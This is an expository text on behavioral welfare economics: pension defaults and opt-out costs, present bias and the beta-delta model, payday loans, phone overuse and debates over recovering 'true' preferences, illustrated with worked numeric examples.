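These increases mostly apply to the first year or two in a job. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane 2025) follows workers for longer, using data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. After 12 months, automatic enrollment had raised contributions considerably, but by 36 months the average gain was modest. Workers who had to sign up themselves did so over time, and Choukhmane finds that the median one caught up within three years. British workers whose employer had enrolled them automatically also saved less in their next job.

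Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, added the effects of leaving a job. They compared about 62,000 employees hired at nine firms in the year after an automatic savings policy began with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Many left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who left took out 42 percent of their balances in cash. After accounting for this, automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. The effect on wealth may be even smaller, since Reuter reports that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

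The small effect doesn't show whether workers wanted to save more. Someone who stays in the plan and cashes out when she changes jobs may never have wanted to save the money, or she may be giving in to the same impatience that would have kept her from signing up. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias explains both cashing out and failing to sign up.

Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. According to NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68 percent of employees in one survey felt that they saved too little. Of every 100 employees, 24 planned to save more within the next two months, but only 3 did so in the next four, which looks like procrastination. However, Scott, Shoven and colleagues calculate in *Is Automatic Enrollment Consistent with a Life Cycle Model?* that young graduates who expect their pay to grow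 and can't easily borrow may do best to save nothing for retirement until their late thirties or early forties, even with a standard employer match. A 25-year-old who stays out of the plan could therefore be making a sound decision, even if she says in a survey that she should save more.

### One choice, five explanations

Suppose Norma stays out of her employer's plan if she has to sign up, and stays in if her employer enrolls her. Economists have offered at least five explanations for behavior like hers:

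- Changing the default takes effort, and she would rather avoid it.
- She means to change it but keeps putting it off.
- She never thinks about it.
- The default rate acts as an anchor and shifts how much she wants to save.
- She reads the default as advice from her employer.

Each explanation has different implications for her welfare. Suppose she has to sign up but hasn't, and the plan would be worth $300 to her. If effort is the explanation, she dislikes the form enough to pay $500 to avoid it. Under the other explanations, she would pay only $20 to avoid it. The table compares what she has lost by staying out with the effects of two policies, a reminder and a rule that she must hand in the form with a yes or a no.

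| Why she stays out | Cost to her of staying out | Effect of a reminder | Effect of making her choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | None; she is $200 better off | None | −$200 |
| Procrastination | $280 | None; she puts it off again | +$280 |
| Inattention | $280 | +$280 | +$280 |
| Anchoring | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| Mistaken for advice | $280 | None | −$20; she says no |

The anchoring row has no figure because the $300 would depend on the default. She might value the plan at $300 after her employer enrolls her and at less than nothing if she has to sign up. The last row assumes that she wrongly took not being enrolled to mean that the plan didn't suit her. If her employer had chosen the default with people like her in mind, following it could be her best choice.

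Madrian and Shea found signs that employees took the default as investment advice. The default never applied to people hired before the company introduced it, but those who joined the plan afterward were more likely to choose the default fund than those who had joined earlier. Inertia can't explain this, because both groups had to make an active choice.

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment with employees in Afghanistan, who could save part of their salary in a special account. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. Blumenstock and colleagues used further treatments to test different explanations, and attributed the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through savings plans. This makes welfare hard to judge, because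 the effort is a real burden, while delay caused by present bias may be a mistake.

### Why the cost of opting out looks so large

Economists often summarize all five explanations in one number, the as-if opt-out cost. This is the smallest cost of opting out that would make a person's behavior sensible if nothing else were holding her back. Estimates for pension plans have reached thousands of dollars, although opting out usually takes only a form or a phone call.

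One reason is that a small cost can produce a long delay. Suppose the form takes $20 worth of effort, each week in the plan is worth $12 to Norma, and she gives half weight to everything that isn't immediate. Filling in the form today costs her $20 and brings a benefit she counts as $6, a net loss of $14. Filling it in next week feels like a loss of only $10. So she decides to do it next week, and when next week comes she makes the same calculation. After a year she has lost $624 to avoid $20 worth of effort. An economist who assumes she has no such bias would conclude that the form costs her at least $624.

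The estimates can also be too high if the economist overstates what people lose by waiting. Suppose Norma earns $40,000 and would like to save 3 percent of it this year and next, with an employer match of 50 cents per dollar on up to 6 percent of pay. If she stays out this year but keeps her job, she can save 6 percent next year and collect both years' match then. An economist who counts this year's match as lost would put her loss at $600 or more, but she loses only a year's growth on the $1,800 that would have been in her account, which is $90 at a 5 percent return.

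When Choukhmane allows for this kind of catching up, an opt-out cost of about $250 is enough to explain the behavior. In his data, fewer workers stay in a plan when the default contribution is higher. We would expect this if people weigh the cost of opting out against how badly the default suits them, and it is harder to explain if they never think about the default.

At $18 an hour, $250 is still almost 14 hours' work, so effort probably doesn't account for all of it. But the case for automatic enrollment is weaker under Choukhmane's estimate than under the older ones. In his model, the policy improves welfare only if the government is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution.

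### Which default should an employer choose?

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that had no default and required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its savings plan. This requirement raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in rule. Three months after being hired, employees had a pattern of saving that took thirty months to emerge under the opt-in rule, which let them put the decision off.

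Carroll and colleagues judge which rule is best by people's long-run preferences, which give no extra weight to the present. They treat the effort of filling in a form as a real loss of welfare and procrastination as an error. By this standard, requiring a choice is best when people are strongly inclined to procrastinate and want such different things that no single default would suit most of them. Automatic enrollment does better if people understand little about saving, because they might choose poorly if required to choose.

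Someone who doesn't accept long-run preferences as the standard can instead use the choices people make under several frames and see how much the verdict changes. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) takes this approach and finds, surprisingly, that the verdict can be nearly the same whether or not it includes the opt-out cost.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Of 100 workers, 80 act as if leaving the default costs $2,000, and 20 act as if it costs $50. In both groups, the plan would make three-quarters of the workers $400 better off and the rest $400 worse off. The first group always keeps the default. In the second group, 15 workers sign up under an opt-in rule, and 5 leave under automatic enrollment.

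| Rule | Workers in the plan | Total gain if the as-if costs are real | Total gain if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 15 | $5,250 | $6,000 |
| Automatic enrollment | 95 | $21,750 | $22,000 |
| Required choice | 75 | −$131,000 | $30,000 |

Automatic enrollment is better than the opt-in rule by $16,500 if the costs are real and by $16,000 if they aren't. The average as-if cost is $1,610, but this average hardly matters to the comparison because people with high costs keep the default and never incur them.

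Requiring a choice changes this, because all 100 workers then incur the cost. It is the best of the three rules if the costs aren't real and by far the worst if they are. A penalty for staying passive creates the same difficulty, and Bernheim and colleagues find that such penalties affect how ambiguous the verdict is. Across their models, they find fairly robust reasons to set the default either at the highest contribution that the employer matches or at zero. Many workers probably want to contribute exactly one of these amounts, since the reward for saving drops above the match limit and nobody can contribute less than zero.

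In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck show that in a broad class of models, an economist can't identify the best policy without deciding how much of the opt-out cost is real. If the cost is real, the best default tends to be one that few people leave. If it isn't, the best policy tends to push people to choose for themselves, provided they choose well.

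The economist may not need to know the exact fraction, though. In the example, automatic enrollment does better than required choice as long as at least 5 percent of the as-if cost is real. For workers who act as if the cost were $2,000, that is $100, and an hour or two of unpleasant paperwork could be that costly. The answer would be less clear if workers' preferences differed more, because automatic enrollment would then suit fewer of them.

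### Learning from people who ignore the default

All these comparisons require knowing how many workers want to be in the plan. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Goldin and Reck propose a way to estimate this number without modeling why defaults work. In lecture slides titled *Section 6*, Cohen (2021) compares their method to a standard one for experiments in which only some people respond to the treatment, which here is the default.

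The first step is to find two similar groups of workers who face different defaults. If Madrian and Shea's groups were otherwise alike, 49 of every 100 workers would join even if they had to sign up. Another 14 would opt out if the company enrolled them. The remaining 37 would keep whichever default they got. This assumes that nobody who would sign up on their own would opt out if enrolled automatically.

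If the 63 workers who choose the same thing under either default are choosing what they prefer, then 49 of them, or 78 percent, prefer to be in the plan. The other 37 workers' choices don't directly show what they prefer. All of them might prefer the plan, or none might, so the share of the whole workforce that prefers it could be anywhere from 49 to 86 percent.

To narrow this range, the economist has to extrapolate from the consistent choosers to the rest. The simplest assumption is that both groups want the same things, which gives 78 percent for everyone. A better approach is to compare workers who are similar in ways the economist can observe. Suppose a different company has 100 older workers and 100 younger ones.

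| | Older | Younger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join under the opt-in rule | 72 | 20 | 92 |
| In the plan under automatic enrollment | 92 | 80 | 172 |
| Consistent choosers | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Share of consistent choosers who join | 90% | 50% | 77% |
| Workers who follow the default | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Estimated number of followers who prefer the plan | 18 | 30 | 48 |

Among the consistent choosers, 77 percent prefer the plan, but they are mostly older, so that figure is a poor estimate for the followers, who are mostly young. If followers prefer the plan at the same rate as consistent choosers in their age group, 48 of the 80 followers prefer it. Adding the 92 workers who join under either rule gives 140 out of 200, or 70 percent.

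This can still go wrong, because followers may differ from consistent choosers of the same age. Perhaps many of the younger followers have debts to pay off, and only 10 of those 60 would prefer the plan. The total who prefer it then falls to 120 out of 200, still a majority, but it includes only 28 of the 80 followers. Consistent choosers get what they want under either default, so only the followers are affected. If the opt-out cost isn't real and everyone's stakes are equal, the opt-in rule is therefore the better default, and an employer who went by what most of its workers want would choose the wrong one.

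The other weak point is the assumption that consistent choices are correct. If a worker stays out of the plan under both defaults because she has never understood the employer match, Goldin and Reck's method counts her as preferring to stay out. P* also counts a mistake as a preference if people make it under every frame.

### Health insurance

Defaults in health insurance raise the same question, and they also show that helping individuals choose better can leave them worse off as a group. Benjamin Handel (2013) studied a large firm that changed its health plans and made all employees choose one. In later years, prices changed, but employees stayed in the same plan unless they switched. Handel compared them with new hires, who had no default plan, and found strong inertia. For some employees, one plan became worse than another whatever happened to their health, and most of those employees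 stayed in it. Employees behaved as if switching cost about $2,000, which Cohen gives as an example of an estimate too implausible to take at face value.

An economist who treats that $2,000 as an error might want to encourage people to switch. But Handel found that reducing inertia would improve individual choices and lower welfare overall, because of how insurers set prices. Suppose a generous plan has 50 healthy members who cost $2,000 each and 50 ill ones who cost $8,000 each, so it has to charge $5,000. If a reminder leads 25 of the healthy members to move to a cheaper plan, the average cost for the rest rises to $6,000. Some people then leave even though they value the generous coverage at more than it costs to cover them. Handel estimated that reducing inertia would roughly double the existing welfare loss from such sorting.

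An economist's judgment of a plan also depends on how much of people's behavior the economist attributes to risk aversion. Cohen describes a study by Handel and Jonathan Kolstad (2015), who combined employees' insurance choices with a survey of what they knew. Most employees chose a comprehensive plan even when it looked like a bad deal. An economist using a standard model would infer that they greatly disliked risk. Accounting for what they didn't know substantially changed the estimate of their risk aversion, and with it the estimated effect of moving everyone to a high-deductible plan.

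In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (2023), Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested whether people consider the effort of opting out at all. They studied low-income people in Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug program for older and disabled people. The government randomly assigned some of them to default plans, so chance determined how well the plan covered their drugs. If effort kept people in their default plans, those with poor coverage should have left much more often than those with good coverage. They were hardly more likely to leave, even when staying meant going without a substantial amount of medication.

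This is strong evidence against effort as the main explanation in that setting, and it contrasts with Choukhmane's finding that workers leave a pension plan more often when the default contribution is higher. It also undermines the idea of using an unattractive default to push people into choosing for themselves, because people who don't react to losing their medication are unlikely to react to a default made worse on purpose.

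Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also found that people who made an active choice did so mostly because of passing events, not because they were always more attentive than others. If the same is true of pensions, Goldin and Reck's extrapolation is more credible, because the people who happened to choose for themselves would want much the same things as those who didn't.

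## Is present bias an error or a preference?

Present bias is the extra weight people give to the present, and one result is that workers put off filling out a pension form. A present-biased worker may have all her facts right, unlike a shopper who forgets a sales tax. Many economists still treat her impatience as an error, and their conclusions about loans and phone use partly depend on that judgment.

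### A plan that changes at lunchtime

The standard model of present bias adds one number, β, to ordinary discounting. At time t, a person acts as if she maximizes

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …),

where u is her utility in each period. The discount factor δ shrinks utility by the same proportion for each further period of delay. β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, shrinks everything that isn't immediate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used this form in 1968, and David Laibson popularized it in 1997. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, defend the model as useful and disciplined, while accepting that it is clearly not "correct."

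Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norma, who must choose between pizza and salad for lunch. To add some numbers, suppose pizza gives her 10 units of utility when she eats it, and salad gives her 12 units later, through better health. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. In the morning both benefits lie ahead, so she counts them as 7 and 8.4 and plans to have the salad. At lunch the pizza counts in full, so she compares 10 with 8.4 and eats the pizza. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because the value of both meals would rise by the same proportion as lunch approached.

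### Three standards for judging her lunch

The long-run criterion measures Norma's welfare with β set to 1, so only δ discounts later payoffs. By this criterion, the salad is better for her, 12 to 10, and the gap between β and 1 is the size of her bias.

Treating a person as a separate self at each date and requiring those selves to agree can't settle whether present bias is an error, because the morning self wants salad for lunch and the lunchtime self wants pizza. Economists who use this standard also usually assume that each self cares only about the present and future, so the last self objects to any plan that leaves her less. This has the odd result that saving everything for the final period always counts as a best plan, even for someone with no present bias.

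P* leaves the two lunches unranked if both of Norma's choices count, but it can still rank one lunch against the other plus some money. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that she might be definitely better off with salad plus 50 cents than with pizza, and definitely better off with pizza plus 75 cents than with salad.

### What P* ranks when people choose in steps

In their Theorem 4, Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly which paths of consumption P* can rank in this model. They count every way of arranging the decision, including those in which the person chooses a little at a time, and they assume that she correctly foresees her later choices. They also set the utility of consuming nothing at zero. One path then ranks above another exactly when

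u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + … is greater than v₁ + β(δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …),

where u is utility along the first path and v is utility along the second. The right-hand side is the second path's decision utility in the first period, which applies β only once. The left-hand side applies β again for every further period of delay, so the first path has to pass a harder test.

The table compares two delayed rewards with 10 units of utility now, again with β = 0.7. The theorem requires δ to be slightly below 1, but setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

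| Reward | Long-run value | First-period decision utility | Value discounted at βδ every period | Does P* rank it above 10 now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units next period | 16 | 11.2 | 11.2 | Yes |
| 16 units two periods on | 16 | 11.2 | 7.84 | No |

Norma would never take 10 units now if she could have 16 next period, no matter how the decision is arranged. If she waits, she will pass up the 16 only for something she values at least as much at that time, so waiting is worth at least 0.7 × 16, or 11.2, to her today.

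With the longer delay, an extra option in the middle can change her choice. Suppose she can take 10 units now or wait. If she waits, she can take 12 units next period or wait again for the 16. Next period she would take the 12, because the 16 would then count for only 11.2. She foresees this, and because 12 units next period count for only 8.4 today, she takes the 10. Since she chose the 10 while the 16 were available, P* can't rank the 16 higher.

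The long-run criterion and Norma's first-period self both favor the 16 units at either delay. Her later selves also prefer 16 units two periods later to a reward that is already in the past. P* supports a weaker conclusion because it also counts the choice she makes when she expects her next self not to follow the plan.

That caution makes P* almost useless over long horizons if the periods are short. Suppose each period is a day and β is 0.95, a mild bias. A reward 30 days away must then be about 47 units before P* ranks it above 10 units today, although the first-period self would wait for 11. A reward a year away must be more than 100 million times as large as the immediate one. Bernheim and Rangel therefore expect the criterion to help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

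### Leaving out step-by-step choices

P* ranks many more pairs of options if the economist excludes choices that people make in steps and keeps only those that settle a whole plan at once. Bernheim and Rangel reason that a single binding decision reflects one coherent perspective, while a decision made in steps mixes several. Their Theorem 11 shows that, with this restriction and an ordinary budget that lets a person shift consumption between periods in small amounts, the best plan is the one her first-period self would choose.

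For example, suppose Norma can have either a full breakfast followed by pizza or a smaller breakfast followed by salad, and the smaller breakfast gives her 1 unit less utility. At breakfast, she values the salad lunch at 8.4 and the pizza lunch at 7, so she prefers the salad plan. By lunchtime she has already eaten breakfast and can no longer choose between the plans. Only her choice at breakfast compares them, so P* ranks the pizza plan lower. Her lunchtime preference doesn't count because she can't change the past, not because she has misunderstood anything.

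If the first period is short, its extra weight hardly matters. The first-period self weighs all later periods against each other using δ alone, so her judgment comes close to the long-run criterion. But this result depends on when the analysis begins, because if it begins at lunch, the first-period self is the one who wants pizza.

Requiring agreement among selves leads to the same plans (Theorem 12). Nobody can choose past consumption, so economists can't test what later selves think of it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore accept a plan as best only if it meets the agreement requirement whatever later selves feel about the past. Saving everything for the final period no longer qualifies automatically, since the last self might wish she had consumed earlier.

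These theorems strengthen the case for the long-run view, but they rely on excluding step-by-step choices, and that exclusion isn't based on evidence that those choices are mistakes. When Norma took the 10 units, she understood all her options and correctly predicted her own behavior. Bernheim and Rangel also concede that any choice is coherent on its own, so coherence alone doesn't determine how many choices to exclude.

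### Should the earlier self decide?

A simpler argument for the long-run view is that Norma's earlier selves outnumber her lunchtime self. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday she wants salad for Thursday's lunch, and she switches to pizza only when lunch arrives. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that Norma may rarely think about lunch in advance and decide at the counter every day, in which case most of her actual decisions favor pizza. Her lunchtime self may also be the better judge, since people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete.

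Advocates of the long-run view also point out that people will give something up for commitment, meaning a restriction on their own later choices. If Norma pays a dollar in the morning for a salad order she can't change, that is good evidence that she expects to be tempted and wants to keep herself from giving in. But like Norman's choice of when to order, it can't show which self is right because, as Bernheim and Rangel note, she has to make any such choice before the meal, when she already favors salad.

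A preference can also explain the payment. In a theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, people care about which options they have as well as which one they choose, so Norma might pay to keep pizza off the menu because resisting it is unpleasant. She would then have one consistent set of preferences and no bias to correct.

Bernheim's main objection is that the β-δ formula fits Norma's behavior equally well whether her morning choice or her lunchtime choice reflects her welfare. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment but "over-intellectualize" when they plan. The morning choice would then be the biased one, and an economist who set β to 1 would be removing the part of the formula that tracks her welfare. Calling her lunchtime choice "weakness of will" doesn't settle the question because, as Bernheim and Taubinsky argue, the phrase assumes that her real aim is the one she had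 in the morning.

On Bernheim's own test, β by itself isn't a mistake. Norma knows what pizza tastes like and what it does to her health, and she weighs the two differently at different times. To call her choice a mistake, an economist would need evidence that the moment of choice distorts her understanding, as in the argument that drug cues produce a faulty forecast. Without such evidence, the long-run criterion is a value judgment that choice data don't establish, though it may be a reasonable one, especially for people who endorse their plans on reflection.

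### Not knowing one's own bias

People can also be wrong about how present-biased they will be. Economists write β̃ for the value of β that a person expects her future selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̃ equal to β, while a naive one has β̃ above β and expects to be more patient than she will be. Naivety is a false belief, so an economist can call it a mistake without deciding which self's preferences should count.

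Naivety about present bias can do far more damage than the bias itself. Norma lost $624 by putting off pension paperwork that would have cost her $20 to do, because she always expected to do it the next week. If she had known she would keep putting it off, she would have waited a week at most. She gives the future half weight, so to her a two-week delay would save $10 and cost $12.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 1999) shows that this pattern is general for activities with an immediate cost, where a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. When the reward is immediate, it can severely harm only sophisticated people. The choice among 10 units now, 12 next period and 16 after that is a small-scale example of the second case. A naive Norma would wait for the 16, give in next period and get 12. The sophisticated Norma expected to give in, so she took the 10. Correcting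 a false belief can therefore leave someone worse off, even by the long-run criterion.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured both β and naivety. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83, meaning that they cut the value of later outcomes by 17 percent. Their predictions suggested that they expected to cut it by at most about 4 percent, and so understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias.

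The wrong predictions are errors under any welfare standard, but choosing less work when it is immediate is an error only under the long-run criterion. In the same study, participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks if they decided just after working instead of just before. This complicates the long-run criterion, because if tiredness can affect plans for future work, people don't always make those plans calmly.

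In another effort experiment, Fedyk found that participants expected present bias in other people but showed almost no awareness of their own. They evidently understood the idea but failed to apply it to themselves, which strengthens the case for calling naivety a misunderstanding.

The size of β is less certain. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) found very little inconsistency in people's choices about when to receive money. That may be because someone who receives money today doesn't have to spend it today. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. An estimate of β from choices that may never take effect could therefore be a poor guide to how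 people choose when the consequence is certain.

### Payday borrowers

Payday loans are small loans that are usually due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent. Critics say borrowers fall into a cycle of debt they neither expect nor want. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested both parts of this claim with 1,205 customers of a lender in Indiana.

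The borrowers mostly anticipated that they would borrow again. On average, they put their chance of doing so within eight weeks at 70 percent, and 74 percent of the comparison group did. The 103 experts whom the researchers surveyed had expected this gap to be 30 percentage points instead of 4. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance by 20 points, while the others were right on average. Payday borrowers may predict their own behavior better than laboratory participants do because the stakes are high and they get repeated, clear feedback.

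To find out whether borrowers wanted to change their behavior, the researchers offered a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose Norma expects a 70 percent chance of borrowing without the reward and a 50 percent chance with it. The reward is like a $100 gift plus a $100 charge for borrowing. She expects to pay the charge half the time, for an average loss of $50. There is also a 20 percent chance that the reward leads her to give up a loan worth $50 to her on average, an expected loss of about $10. If she doesn't mind risk and is content with her future choices, the reward is worth about $40 to her.

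Borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more than this kind of calculation implies, so Norma would value it at $52. They also disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuations, so the true premium for avoiding debt was probably larger. Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that the average β is between 0.74 and 0.83 and that borrowers are almost fully aware of their present bias.

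They then used the estimates to simulate regulation. Under a $500 cap on loans, borrowers got 89 to 96 percent as much benefit as they would have without present bias. Banning the loans made borrowers worse off. Limiting repeat borrowing helped in some versions of the model by leading people to repay faster.

These results use the long-run criterion. Allcott and colleagues expect that a different standard would probably strengthen the case against most regulation. So their argument for limiting repeat borrowing depends on treating impatience as an error, but their argument against a ban doesn't. Inexperienced borrowers are a separate case, because better information could correct their forecasts whether welfare is judged by their long-run or their present preferences.

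### Time on phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a similar test in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They recorded how long participants spent on web browsers and on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube. Some participants could set daily time limits that took effect the next day and were usually impossible to override immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and participants valued three more weeks of access to the feature at $4.20 on average.

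People sometimes accept a commitment device because they are confused or want to please the researcher. Those explanations are less likely here because participants kept the limits for 12 weeks. However, the surveys helped them set limits to match their ideal use, and only 5 percent had used such an app before, so the feature without this guidance would probably have had a smaller effect.

The researchers also found that heavy use today increases use later. When they paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut, use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 12 minutes a day lower three to six weeks after the payments ended. Allowing for this habit, they estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

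In a policy brief with the same main title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the resulting loss at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American users. The brief appeared three months after a March 2026 court decision that held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year, so overuse doesn't imply that people would be better off without social media.

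Participants behaved as if an hour on the apps were worth $1.09 more than they had judged in advance, and this led to about 24 extra minutes a day. Those minutes cost them half of $1.09 an hour on average, which gives the loss figure of 22 cents a day. This takes the long-run view, because the benchmark is what people would choose for themselves in advance. If the economist instead trusts the self who is holding the phone, the same demand curves imply that giving up those minutes would cost the participant 22 cents a day. If both selves count, P* can't show whether the extra minutes help or harm the participant. The calculation also leaves out how a lasting change in habits would affect people's enjoyment, which the experiment couldn't measure.

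Participants' reports of their own well-being modestly support the long-run view. Those paid to cut back reported a small overall improvement, mainly in concentration, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The effect of the time limits on overall well-being was smaller still and could easily be due to chance.

Only part of the overuse involves a clear misunderstanding. Participants underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, which implies they failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation. In the main version of the model, correcting that belief wouldn't reduce their screen time, because people act on the temptation they feel in the moment whether or not they foresaw it.

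## Are there true preferences to recover, and should welfare rest on them?

When economists set β to 1 or correct for an overlooked tax, they often describe the result as what the person really wants. That assumes she has settled preferences underneath her biases. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term they take from Hausman, and argue that psychology gives no general reason to think such preferences exist.

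They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, competing energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. People would rather pay less for the same thing, so an economist can compare their choices with that preference.

True preferences are harder to identify in the case of coffee mugs. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it. Their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. Owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

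### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves." They explain that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

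Suppose a customer called Joe chooses whichever food is at the front, cream cake or fruit. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and who knows every published fact, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. Would the SuperReasoner choose the same food wherever the cake was placed?

Thaler and Sunstein's advice works only if SuperReasoner would choose the same food whichever one was at the front. If he also took whatever was at the front, cake would be best for Joe whenever the director put cake there, and fruit would be best whenever she put fruit there, so the advice wouldn't help her decide which to display. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein rely on the assumption that SuperReasoner's choice wouldn't depend on the display, but don't defend it.

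SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. He can't work out from these facts how much health is worth giving up for a given amount of enjoyment. If he has no settled view about that, he can't rank the two foods by reasoning, and he still feels Joe's inclination to take the one at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that inclination.

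Even if a rational person has to rank everything, the director would have no way to discover the ranking. SuperReasoner could make one up and stick to it, but Joe has never done so. The risk of exploitation also doesn't show that people need a stable ranking. A trader can lead people with inconsistent choices through a series of swaps that leaves them poorer. But someone who refuses every swap is safe from this, even though no stable ranking of goods can explain her behavior.

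Infante and colleagues say that purification treats people as if each had an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. Even if the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, as some psychologists propose, the slow system may not be such an agent. It evolved later and may mostly support the fast one, so there is no obvious reason to expect that it can rank every option by itself.

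This argument shows only that an economist can't infer a mistake just because Joe's choice changed with the display. Joe may well still have chosen wrongly if he failed to see the fruit.

### Two ways to correct the same choices

Even a person who wants to choose consistently may have several ways to do so. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example with two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

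| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people strictly prefer A to B and D to C. Expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, rules this out because it implies that anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

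The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out axioms for the theory, at first preferred A and D. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every gamble. For 89 of the tickets, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so only the other 11 tickets matter. On those, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, so he kept A and switched from D to C.

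Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical correction in 2001. They fit a model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, then replace those weights with the true probabilities. Suppose that, in the fitted model, the larger prize is worth 1.2 times as much as the smaller one to a woman who chose A and D. With the true probabilities, B scores 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 = 1.01 against 1 for A, and D scores 0.12 against 0.11 for C. The correction keeps D and replaces A with B, the opposite of what Savage did. Both corrections produce consistent choices, so we can't tell from consistency alone which of her original choices was wrong.

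Infante and colleagues also ask what the woman got wrong. The experimenter has just told her that B has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing, and she would say so if asked. The model shows only that she chose as if she believed the chance were different.

Infante and colleagues don't object to the same calculation if economists claim less for it. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor may adjust the answers to fit a workable model, much as an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. Infante and colleagues call this regularization. The doctor can then make a decision, but can't claim to have found out what the patient really wanted.

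### Does regret reveal what Joe wants?

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He described a Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that Joe's underlying preference is for fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the story. In their version, Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict about keeping their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to settle for fruit. They reject asking Joe which setting best represents his true self. That question has the same problem as asking Norman when he would rather order lunch.

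This is a good reason not to rely on regret from only one setting, but the reply works partly by changing Hausman's example. If Joe regretted the cake everywhere, even while paying for it at the counter, he would have no opposing judgment. Hausman's approach can therefore identify some preferences, but only for people whose considered judgments are more consistent than their choices.

Hausman also suggested testing people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that economists can always identify such settings. For some pairs of options, people systematically choose one but put a higher price on the other. Choosing and pricing both seem like fair ways to find out what someone prefers, so an economist would need a further reason to trust one over the other.

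### Purification as coherence

Economists can also define purified preferences without assuming a hidden reasoner. They can find the smallest change to a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences that would make them all fit together, and count the preferences in the revised set as purified. Whether a preference counts then depends on how well it fits with the rest of what the person thinks, not on the mental process that produced it.

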